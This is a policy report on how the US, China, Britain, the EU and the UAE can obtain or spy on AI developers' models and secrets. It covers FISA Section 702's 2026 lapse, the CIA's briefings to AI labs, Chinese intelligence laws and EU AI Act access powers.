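1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification. It sets out procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. The court may approve it for up to a year, without reviewing individual targets.
2. The agencies choose targets and direct American providers to help collect their communications.

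Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Each must be a foreigner the agency reasonably believes is outside the United States. The law also forbids reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner abroad to spy on a particular person in the United States.

The programme still collects information about Americans. In a fact sheet defending it, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats explain that this happens when a target talks to or about a US person, a category in which they include companies. If a targeted Chinese researcher emailed a friend about an unpublished OpenAI method, the NSA could collect the message without targeting OpenAI.

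### Which providers it reaches

The original law covered phone companies, email services, providers of computer storage or processing to the public, and other communication providers with access to messages. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that the law did not cover one company, and an appeals court agreed. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data centre for cloud computing.

Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels and other public accommodation, community facilities and places that serve food. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties, told Congress that this covers "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations (Goitein, 2026). The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to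 the type of company in the court case, but the statute contains no such limit.

The new wording clearly covers a company that rents out servers in a data centre. The older wording probably already covered an AI service such as ChatGPT or Claude, because it processes and stores what its users send. No public court ruling settles whether chats with an AI system are communications in the sense the law requires. If they are, an agency could direct an American developer to hand over the chats of a foreign target abroad.

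That would make American developers useful for spying on Chinese ones. The distillation campaigns that US agencies described in September sent millions of queries to American models. If an agency could tie an account to a foreigner abroad and expected the account to yield foreign intelligence, Section 702 might let the agency read the queries and learn what a Chinese company was trying to teach its models.

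Section 702 is a poor way to get a developer's own secrets. A directive under the law requires help with collecting a target's communications, and model weights stored on a server are not anyone's communications. The NSA could use Section 702 to collect weights that a target sent through an American provider, but not to search the provider's research files.

### The lapse and the fight over renewal

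Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The 2024 law set it at 20 April 2026, and Congress then moved it to 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass an extension, and the next day the section lapsed for the first time. Members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans. Democratic support had also collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

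Collection did not stop, because the FISA court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March and the law keeps existing orders and directives in effect until they expire. The Brennan Center puts the expiry date at 17 March 2027. The court has not published its order, so outsiders cannot check which kinds of foreign intelligence it covers or whether they include intelligence on China's AI industry.

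Officials disagreed about how secure this arrangement was. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, said continued collection was "not a certainty" and predicted serious litigation, News From The States reported. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was not a horrific risk but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any risk (Michigan Public, 2026).

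The law supports the view that collection will continue. Providers keep their protection from lawsuits when they comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a similar case from 2008, in which Yahoo resisted a directive under an earlier law that had expired and the court ruled that the directive still applied.

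By November, supporters were trying to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting until the new year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Civil liberties groups opposed using the defence bill. Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, argued that mass surveillance was too important to be decided in a bill that Congress has to pass.

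The negotiators released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. The brief announcement from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) does not mention Section 702. The section remains lapsed until Congress passes a renewal and the president signs it.

Without a renewal, the agencies will generally need individual orders after March for collection that Section 702 now covers. This would make little difference to an engineer in San Francisco, who was never a lawful target under Section 702. It could protect a private Chinese developer, because the government would have to show probable cause that the company was a foreign power or its agent, which might be difficult if Beijing did not control it. The agencies could still spy on the company outside the United States. In June, two Republican senators suggested drafting an executive order to fill any gap.

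### Three targets

Suppose US agencies are interested in an employee of an American developer in San Francisco, a Swiss engineer who works for the same developer in Zurich, and a Chinese developer in Hangzhou.

| Target | Collection inside the United States | Collection abroad | Main limit on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in San Francisco | Individual FISA order or criminal warrant | An order is still necessary to target a citizen or permanent resident who is in the country | Officials must suspect work for a foreign power, or a crime |
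| Swiss engineer in Zurich | Section 702 directive until the certification expires; generally an individual order after that | Executive Order 12333, without a court | The engineer must not be a means of targeting someone in the United States |
| Chinese developer in Hangzhou | As for the Swiss engineer | Executive Order 12333, without a court | No collection merely to help US companies compete |

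The employee in San Francisco has the strongest protection. The government cannot use Section 702 to target anyone known to be in the United States, including a Chinese citizen on a work visa. But if the employee writes to the engineer in Zurich and the engineer is a target, the NSA collects the exchange. The FBI may later be able to search those messages for the employee's name with the approval of a supervisor or an attorney. A federal trial court held in 2025 that the government generally needs a warrant for such a search. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, it was the first court to do so, and the case was still under appeal in March 2026. CSIS's *Section 702* argues the opposite and notes that the FISA court has held four times that the government needs no separate warrant to search messages it lawfully holds.

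The engineer in Zurich gets little protection from having an American employer. Liu (2023), in *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, explains that the law on overseas targets is based mainly on the target's nationality, not on where the agency collects the messages. An agency could target the engineer to learn about an approach by Chinese recruiters. It should not target the engineer to read the head office's plans, because FISA treats a company as a person and bans reverse targeting, which means targeting someone abroad in order to spy on a person in the United States. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two purposes apart, because the same mailbox would contain both kinds of message.

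An American citizen in the Zurich office would have lost some protection in June, when Section 704 of the same law also expired. That section required a court order to target US persons abroad for foreign intelligence. Executive Order 12333 still requires the attorney general to find probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, but collection carried out abroad no longer needs a judge's approval.

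US law mostly gives intelligence agencies a choice of methods for spying on the developer in Hangzhou. The NSA can direct an American email provider to hand over the messages of the company's foreign employees abroad, if it expects them to contain foreign intelligence. It can also hack the company's servers, and the CIA can recruit its staff. None of these methods requires an individual court order. Chinese law forbids them, and China would punish a source it caught.

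### Secrets for American companies

US agencies may collect a foreign company's trade secrets for national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Obama put this rule in writing in 2014. President Biden repeated it in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022, which says it is not a legitimate aim to collect such secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies".

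The order still appears to be in force. An EU court relied on the order's safeguards in September 2025 when it upheld an agreement on sending Europeans' data to the United States, and reporters asked the CIA about compliance with the order in December 2026.

They asked because the Washington Post reported on 8 December that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence about China's AI work with leading American developers. The aim was to help the developers keep their lead, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The briefings cover China's AI strategy, where China is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies want.

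TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that one current and two former officials confirmed the programme, and that one of the former officials said the CIA had set up a new unit to run it. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was. The companies either declined to comment or did not respond. The CIA declined to comment, including on how the briefings fit with the 2022 order. The current official said Congress knew about the briefings.

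China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the next day that Beijing was "gravely concerned". Stan (2026) reported in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that she accused US agencies of treating competition as a security problem and said they had "stolen trade secrets from other countries".

Judging by the reported aim, the CIA appears to have broken the rule. Helping a few named companies stay ahead of their Chinese competitors is hard to distinguish from giving them a competitive advantage. It could also put other American companies at a disadvantage, a risk that officials gave as one reason for the old policy. A start-up competing with OpenAI, for example, would have to find out for itself which Chinese methods had failed.

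The CIA has several possible defences. The 2022 order covers signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, but the CIA also gets information from human sources. The order restricts why agencies may collect information, but does not clearly forbid them from sharing what they collected for another reason. It also allows agencies to collect trade secrets to protect national security, and officials in both parties regard AI as a matter of national security. The CIA could also cite a precedent from the Cold War, when it stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles.

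The precedent is weaker than it looks, because those contractors built weapons for the government, whereas AI developers sell mostly to the public. The national security defence is stronger, but it could justify almost any collection on a major AI company. If the CIA chose Chinese targets based on what American developers wanted to know, commercial advantage would become one of the purposes of collection, whatever the official reason.

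The legality of the briefings depends largely on their content. A warning that Chinese spies are after a particular chip design is ordinary defensive advice, which US agencies have long given companies. A Chinese developer's unpublished training method would clearly be a trade secret. News that a Chinese laboratory had abandoned an approach falls between the two, and could save an American developer months of work. From the published facts, it is clearer that the CIA has broken with a long-standing policy than that it has violated the text of the 2022 order. Congress or the CIA's inspector general could settle the question by comparing the briefings with the instructions the agency gave its collectors.

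### Espionage in international law

No treaty contains a general ban on peacetime spying between states, and lawyers disagree about what follows. Some argue that spying is lawful because states may do what international law does not prohibit, and they add that nearly all states spy. Others reply that an agent who secretly operates on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, however common the practice is. A third group thinks international law does not regulate spying at all, since governments punish foreign spies while employing their own.

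The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself but that the method used may be. For example, an operation that damaged a data centre's cooling system while copying files could break the law because of the damage. The experts disagreed about whether operations that only copy data remotely are lawful, which is the case most relevant to model weights.

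The International Court of Justice has come close to ruling on spying once. Timor-Leste had accused Australia of bugging its government offices during negotiations over oil and gas, and Australia seized documents from one of Timor-Leste's lawyers. In 2014 the court ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers. Timor-Leste dropped the case after Australia returned the documents, so the court never ruled on the spying.

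In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage, and the G20 governments adopted similar language that year. These are political promises rather than binding treaties. They also leave room for a state to steal AI secrets if it says the purpose is defence, as either government could. A developer that lost its weights to a foreign agency would therefore have little chance of a remedy under international law.

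### Whether anyone can enforce the limits

At home, much depends on a court that hears mainly from the government. A target cannot oppose an application it does not know about, and only the government can appeal against a refusal. The 2024 law reduced this imbalance slightly by normally requiring the court to appoint an independent adviser when it reviews a Section 702 certification, and by allowing senior members of Congress to attend its hearings.

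The FBI's record shows that written limits can fail on a large scale. From 2020 to early 2022, its staff made more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. They looked up protesters, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign. An official curious about a developer could misuse the same databases, though none of these examples involves a technology company's secrets.

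Defenders of the system reply that oversight exposed the abuses and led to reforms. The FISA court criticised the violations, the government released its findings, and Congress tightened the rules in 2024. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein objects that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

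The defence is reasonable but incomplete. Reviewers found the violations and the rules changed, but only after hundreds of thousands of improper searches. For an AI developer, such a review may come too late, because its most valuable secrets may be out of date before an audit begins. Reviewers also need records, such as the certifications, directives and search logs that Section 702 produces. No judge reviews collection abroad under Order 12333, and the public learned of the Google taps from a leak.

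A developer would find it hard to enforce the limits itself. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to people the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. People who suspect surveillance can rarely prove it, since the evidence is usually classified. Someone facing prosecution may have a better chance of challenging the surveillance, since the government must disclose that it is using evidence from FISA surveillance.

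A developer that receives a Section 702 directive can challenge it to defend its users' messages. But if an agency intercepted the developer's own messages somewhere else, the developer would probably never find out, and so could not challenge the interception.

The engineer in Zurich has one remedy that the company in Hangzhou lacks. Executive Order 14086 lets people from approved places, which include the EU, Britain and Switzerland but not China, complain to a special review body about unlawful signals intelligence. The reviewers do not tell them whether the US government spied on them, only that the review either found no violation or led to an order for a suitable remedy.

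### Whom the limits protect

American developers and their staff in the United States have legal protection against covert collection by their own government. Intelligence agencies need evidence of espionage or crime to use the most intrusive methods, and the law gives them no general permission to spy on a US company to learn what its models can do. This supports the view that the home government will mostly ask for access. But if the government breaks these rules, the developer may not find out in time to protect anything.

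Agencies can lawfully get around some of the limits. An employee may volunteer information to the FBI, and agencies can buy commercial data about people's movements and contacts, a practice civil liberties groups want Congress to stop. Order 12333 bars an agency from asking others to do what the order forbids it to do itself, but does not clearly bar it from accepting information that an ally collected unasked.

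Foreign staff overseas have much less protection, and foreign subsidiaries may have little more. A Chinese developer in Hangzhou has almost no protection from US agencies except its own security measures and the requirement that collection serve a national security purpose. An American developer has equally little protection from China's agencies, because US law does not bind them.

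## How state involvement differs between national systems

AI engineers do similar work in the United States, Britain, France and China, but the law on what the state can learn about that work differs widely. The systems differ mainly in who owns and funds the developers, what the state may demand from them, what its intelligence services may collect, and who can refuse or review a request. China's government has the broadest powers on paper, but there is much less public evidence about how much it knows.

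### Who owns China's developers

Private investors own most of China's leading AI developers. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that paid for its early research, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Z.AI has closer ties to the state. In 2025 it raised money from city-owned investors in Hangzhou and Zhuhai.

A small shareholding can also give the state influence. In 2021 a state-owned firm bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Officials use such "golden shares" mainly to control online content. A state-appointed director can ask about a company's models, but the share doesn't entitle the state to a copy of them.

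The Communist Party is present inside companies too. Chinese law requires companies to support Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou also assigned officials to 100 companies, including Alibaba. The city said the officials would help with paperwork and communication and would not interfere in the business. These arrangements give officials contacts inside the companies, but there is little public evidence that the contacts pass on technical secrets.

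### The duty to assist Chinese intelligence

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep that work secret. Other articles allow intelligence officers to ask for this help and, with approval, to enter restricted premises and read files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

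Lawyers disagree about how much a company must do under Article 7. In 2018 two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, acting for the equipment maker Huawei, told the US communications regulator that the law did not let the state force a company to plant spying tools in its products. They relied partly on the words "in accordance with law" and on another article that protects people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the written limits matter little if a company has no independent court to enforce them.

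China's 2017 intelligence law may have changed less than its reputation suggests. A Lawfare analysis showed that the Counterespionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law already granted similar powers. It still found a change of emphasis, because the older Counterespionage Law was mainly about stopping foreign spies, while the 2017 law requires help with a wide range of intelligence work. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as writing down existing practice and adding some significant new principles.

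Sources also disagree about whether the duty to help Chinese intelligence applies outside China. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, reads Article 7 of the intelligence law as binding "all Chinese everywhere". It adds that the law partly backfired, because foreign governments and companies began to scrutinise Chinese citizens and firms more closely. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) describes a similar duty in China's 2015 National Security Law more narrowly, as applying to companies and citizens within China. It also warns that Chinese employees of American firms in China may have to help the state's intelligence services.

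Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law sets no geographical limit on the duty to assist intelligence work, but China can't send police to arrest a researcher in California who ignores it. Officials would have to pressure the researcher through relatives or property in China, as intelligence professionals described to Harris and Harris, and they could do that without the law. The duty is much easier to enforce inside China, because a developer there also needs the state's goodwill for licences, contracts and access to chips.

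### Data, software flaws and registration

Several other laws give officials more specific powers. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security officers need data for a criminal investigation or for national security. These requests need "strict" approval, but not from an independent judge. Under the revised Counterespionage Law of 2023, a senior official of the state security service can authorise an inspection of a company's computers. According to National Counterintelligence and Security Center analysts, the revision also widened the definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security. An unpublished training method could therefore fall within it.

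China's rule on software flaws is narrower than Nevo describes, though still demanding. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule encourages, but does not require, others who find flaws to report them. A developer whose AI model finds a flaw in its own cloud software must therefore report it, and the ministry shares such reports with other agencies.

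China's industry ministry penalized Alibaba's cloud business for not reporting a software flaw to it, even though the duty to report was unclear. In November 2021 one of the company's engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by companies around the world, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry heard about the flaw from others and suspended a cooperation agreement with the cloud business for six months. The engineer had followed normal international practice and evidently didn't think he had to tell the state first, but the penalty gave other companies a reason to do so.

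China also registers AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. They can therefore gain some algorithmic insights, which American officials don't usually get by testing a finished model.

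The registration rules have two large gaps. The assessment concentrates on the content a model produces, starting with content that threatens the political system, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it can hack or do AI research. The rules also exempt models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in China, so a developer that kept its best model in-house would not have to register it. The American testing programme has the same weakness. Officials could still learn about the model through the broader security laws, but they would need to know what to ask for.

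### Travel limits and signs of independence

In 2026 China tightened its control over the people who build AI. It already required some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before leaving the country. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. The restrictions are not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted specialist's family, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's report.

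New exit rules that took effect on 15 September allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on technology exports and endangered industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), said outsiders would learn how China used this "wide remit" only once there were cases. The approvals reported by Bloomberg go further, because they apply to people nobody has accused of breaking a rule.

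China also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The Manus case and the travel limits are strong evidence that the state can stop secrets and skilled people from leaving. They are weaker evidence of how much it knows about the companies' research, since an official can hold someone's passport without understanding their work.

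Other evidence suggests that the companies have a good deal of independence. InternetUA also reported that in September China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If the regulator could see everything inside the companies, it would not have needed to investigate. But it may have known the answer already and opened the investigation to punish the companies or warn others.

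Official attention also seems to have followed DeepSeek's rise rather than caused it. The company started work on large models in 2023 with its parent's money and chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Officials may have noticed the company earlier, but no public evidence suggests that they directed its research before the meeting.

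Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which a state that wanted to keep every advance secret would probably not allow. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two such models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open release is only moderate evidence of independence from the state, because Beijing's plans encourage it as a way to spread Chinese technology. A company may also publish one model and keep a stronger one private.

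### Britain's access by consent

Google DeepMind, the best-known AI developer in Britain, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. British law covers its offices and staff there, and American law covers its parent, so both governments can make demands of it. Most of the other models that British officials want to test come from US-based companies.

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. The institute has found dozens of weaknesses by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. It also helps developers strengthen their safeguards. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work with Anthropic and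 OpenAI as voluntary.

In May 2026 the voluntary approach seemed to be growing. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give models to both the American and British testing bodies. By September, Kelly was covering reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold their new models from Britain.

In October, the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to newspaper reports summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). If those reports are right, a company's willingness would not have been enough for Britain, because the US government could still refuse. A foreign government that relies on voluntary access therefore needs the consent of both the company and the company's home government.

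British politicians disagree about whether to make testing compulsory. In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of powers to demand models and to stop dangerous development, and the lack of controls on internal deployment.

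A British law requiring developers to share their models would work best for those with staff, servers or customers in Britain. If the American government forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break one country's rules or leave the British market. The law would help more with a company that was free to cooperate but chose not to.

### British warrants and the Apple case

The British government has much stronger powers to gather intelligence than to test AI systems. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept messages normally needs a minister to issue a warrant and a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, to approve it. The judge checks whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant first, and a judge reviews it within three working days.

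The same Act lets agencies hack into computers with a warrant, which can authorise them to copy any information on the equipment. In principle, that could include model weights, which Section 702 in the United States does not cover unless someone sends them as a message. The British law also doesn't require suspicion that a domestic target works for a foreign power. Officials must show that the operation is necessary for a permitted purpose, such as national security, and that they couldn't reasonably get the information less intrusively. On paper, a British developer therefore has less protection from its own government's spies than an American one.

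A minister can also issue a technical capability notice, which makes a communications company keep the ability to help with warrants. The process has several steps:

1. The minister consults the company and considers the cost, the technical difficulty and the number of users affected.
2. A judicial commissioner approves or rejects the notice. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to decide instead.
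3. The company must comply and must not reveal that the notice exists without permission. It can ask the minister for a review.
4. The notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds requirements.

A notice under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* can require a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The government can also serve a notice on a company outside Britain, but can enforce it there only when it supports certain warrants or requests for communications data. Hacking warrants are not among them. Even with a notice in place, officials still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain anyone's messages.

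Apple received such a notice about iCloud, its online storage service. Apple offered a setting that kept the encryption keys on users' own devices, so it couldn't read their files even under a court order. In February 2025 it withdrew the setting in Britain. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a later court filing, the notice would give the government access to data from iCloud users anywhere in the world.

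Apple's first legal challenge ended without a ruling on whether the notice was lawful, and Apple brought a second in 2026 (Figueiredo, 2026, *Apple revives UK encryption fight with second legal challenge*). On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, confirmed that a notice existed. The government had refused to say so for almost two years, even though American officials had discussed it in public. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A government spokesperson said the government is only using the notice to ask Apple to keep helping the police and intelligence agencies as it had for years.

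An AI company that carries or stores users' messages might count as a communications company under the Act, but no public ruling says so. If it did, a notice could make it keep chats in a form that officials could read. A notice would be a poor way to get the company's weights or methods, because it must support a warrant or an authorisation for data. The Apple case shows that a large foreign company that objects can withdraw a product, go to court and wait. It also shows that a court may take two years to act, which is longer than many AI secrets keep their value.

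### Spying for economic well-being

Under the rules on *Lawful interception of communications*, British agencies can get a warrant to protect "the economic well-being of the United Kingdom" if this is also relevant to national security. The information must concern what people outside the British Islands are doing or planning. The government therefore can't use the economic ground just to read a London developer's domestic plans, but it can use the national security ground if the facts support it.

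Open Rights Group's *In the interests of the economic well-being of the United Kingdom* explains that the phrase "economic well-being" comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, which lists it among the reasons for limiting privacy. In 2014, Parliament added to its interception law a requirement that economic well-being be linked to national security, although the official code of practice already required this. The same condition applies to warrants for bulk interception, which GUARDINT's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) treats as a separate category and in which an agency collects large volumes of messages and then searches them.

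American agencies may collect foreign trade secrets for national security but not to help American companies compete. British law includes an economic purpose for collecting intelligence and doesn't specify whether companies may benefit. If GCHQ, Britain's interception agency, learned that a Chinese developer planned to undercut every British supplier of AI for hospitals, it could argue that the plan threatened both the economy and national security.

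The American and Chinese systems may be closer in practice than their official wording suggests. In 2015 China made similar agreements with the United States and, a month later, with Britain not to support the hacking of trade secrets to help their companies compete. American officials can also describe almost any large AI developer as a national security concern. The difference between the systems would matter most for a secret with commercial value but only a weak link to security, such as a cheaper way to run a customer-service chatbot.

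### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has gone furthest among these democracies in giving a regulator a direct right to examine AI models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model for documents and other information. If this isn't enough to judge whether the company is obeying the Act, or if independent scientists warn of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access through the company's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code.

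The EU's duties on model makers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the company can ask the EU's courts to cancel the fine. These powers cover any company that offers its model in the EU, so the Commission can make demands of foreign companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

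A developer can avoid some government demands by staying out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new Llama model that handled images in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Leaving a market permanently would cost a large company far more than delaying one product, so threatening to leave is probably more useful for negotiating than for keeping secrets.

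The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some knowledge of models before release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, because the Act presumes that such a model could pose a systemic risk. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also suggests that the Act doesn't cover a model used only inside a company, if the company doesn't need it to serve customers and its use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's software might not qualify for that exemption, since customers use the resulting products. Until a court or the Commission decides such a case, companies can argue that it does qualify.

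The EU AI Act requires officials to request only the company information they strictly need, keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and protect what they receive against hackers. They collect the information to enforce the Act, which gives intelligence agencies no right to see it. An EU demand is therefore less useful to spies than a Chinese one, although a breach of the Commission's computers would expose the same material.

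### Spying in Europe

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act repeats this. The Commission therefore has no intelligence agency, while France, Germany and the other members run their own under their own laws. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applies when a state orders phone and internet companies to hand over data, even for national security. It largely does not apply when an agency intercepts messages without requiring a company to help.

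France is the most relevant member state because it is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large language models. Mistral is privately owned, and its investors include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French state investment bank, Bpifrance. French law lets intelligence services collect information to defend the country's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests", without the link to national security that Britain requires. A Chinese or American developer would therefore have little basis for objecting to French intelligence collecting information about its business. The prime minister authorises most surveillance after an independent commission gives its opinion, and France's highest administrative court can review it.

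The European Court of Human Rights adds another check. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and whose 46 members include Britain. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), journalists and campaigners challenged the mass interception that Edward Snowden had revealed. The court ruled that states may intercept messages in bulk, but that Britain's old system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. A minister had approved the warrants instead of an independent body. The applications had not described the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and nobody had to approve searches for a named person in advance.

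Britain had already replaced that system by the time of the ruling, and judges now approve bulk warrants. The decision sets standards for how agencies spy but doesn't stop them from spying on an AI developer. In 2023 the same court held that people living abroad can complain about British interception of their messages if it happens in Britain. An engineer in Hangzhou who had reason to suspect interception could in theory bring such a case, but would have no remedy under the American complaints system.

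### When the state owns the developer

In the United Arab Emirates, the state owns some AI developers. The Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon models, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs G42, another leading Emirati AI company. A government in this position doesn't need a special law to learn about an unreleased model, because it can ask the managers it appointed.

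State ownership doesn't necessarily lead to secrecy. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published the weights of its Falcon model in 2023, so other governments could download them. The Emirates also depend on American technology. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security. A foreign government may therefore learn something about a state-backed developer through the conditions it attaches to chips and investment.

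### The systems side by side

The table leaves out the Emirates, where less is publicly known about the limits on the intelligence services.

| System | Who owns and funds developers | What the state may demand | What its spies may collect | Who can refuse or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private investors; the government is a customer | Information for national defence; its right to take unreleased weights is doubtful; testing is voluntary | At home, mostly with individual orders based on spying or crime; much more abroad | Companies can go to court; a secret court reviews some surveillance but not most spying abroad |
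| China | Mostly private investors, plus state funds and a few golden shares | Help with intelligence work, data, reports of software flaws, details of public AI services | Broadly at home and abroad | Security officials approve their own requests; companies have no independent court to turn to |
| Britain | Google and other private owners | Help with warrants from communications companies; testing is voluntary | Messages and files, for national security, serious crime or related economic reasons | A minister and a judge approve most warrants; a tribunal hears complaints |
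| European Union | Private investors, with some state money | Documents and access to models on the EU market | Nothing as a union; each member state has its own rules | EU courts review the Commission; national bodies and the Strasbourg court review spying |

### Do authoritarian states see everything?

People often assume that an authoritarian government knows everything its AI companies are doing, while a democratic one knows little. Arnold has doubts about infiltrating Chinese developers partly because he holds a similar view of China. He wrote in AI Frontiers that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time, and that China has far fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance.

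Chinese law supports the assumption that a company in Hangzhou could not realistically stop state security officers from seeing a model they knew about and wanted to see. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, then won one court case over its treatment and lost another. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its own intelligence services. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese law requires companies to keep such requests secret, so a quiet refusal would leave no public trace.

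Officials also have to find out what to ask about, and fear can make that harder. A founder who expects the state to restrict the staff's travel or take over a successful project has a reason to understate progress, while a local official who promised results has a reason to exaggerate it. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a Chinese province, admitted that local governments there had inflated their fiscal figures for several years. If Beijing can't always trust fiscal figures from its own officials, it may also struggle to judge a private company's reports about a technology few officials understand.

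American officials have early access to models from five leading developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, so the assumption about democracies is out of date, at least for the United States. If Chinese officials rely mainly on the registration tests, American officials may well have better measurements of what American models can do than Chinese officials have of Chinese ones, though nobody outside the Chinese government knows what else it tests.

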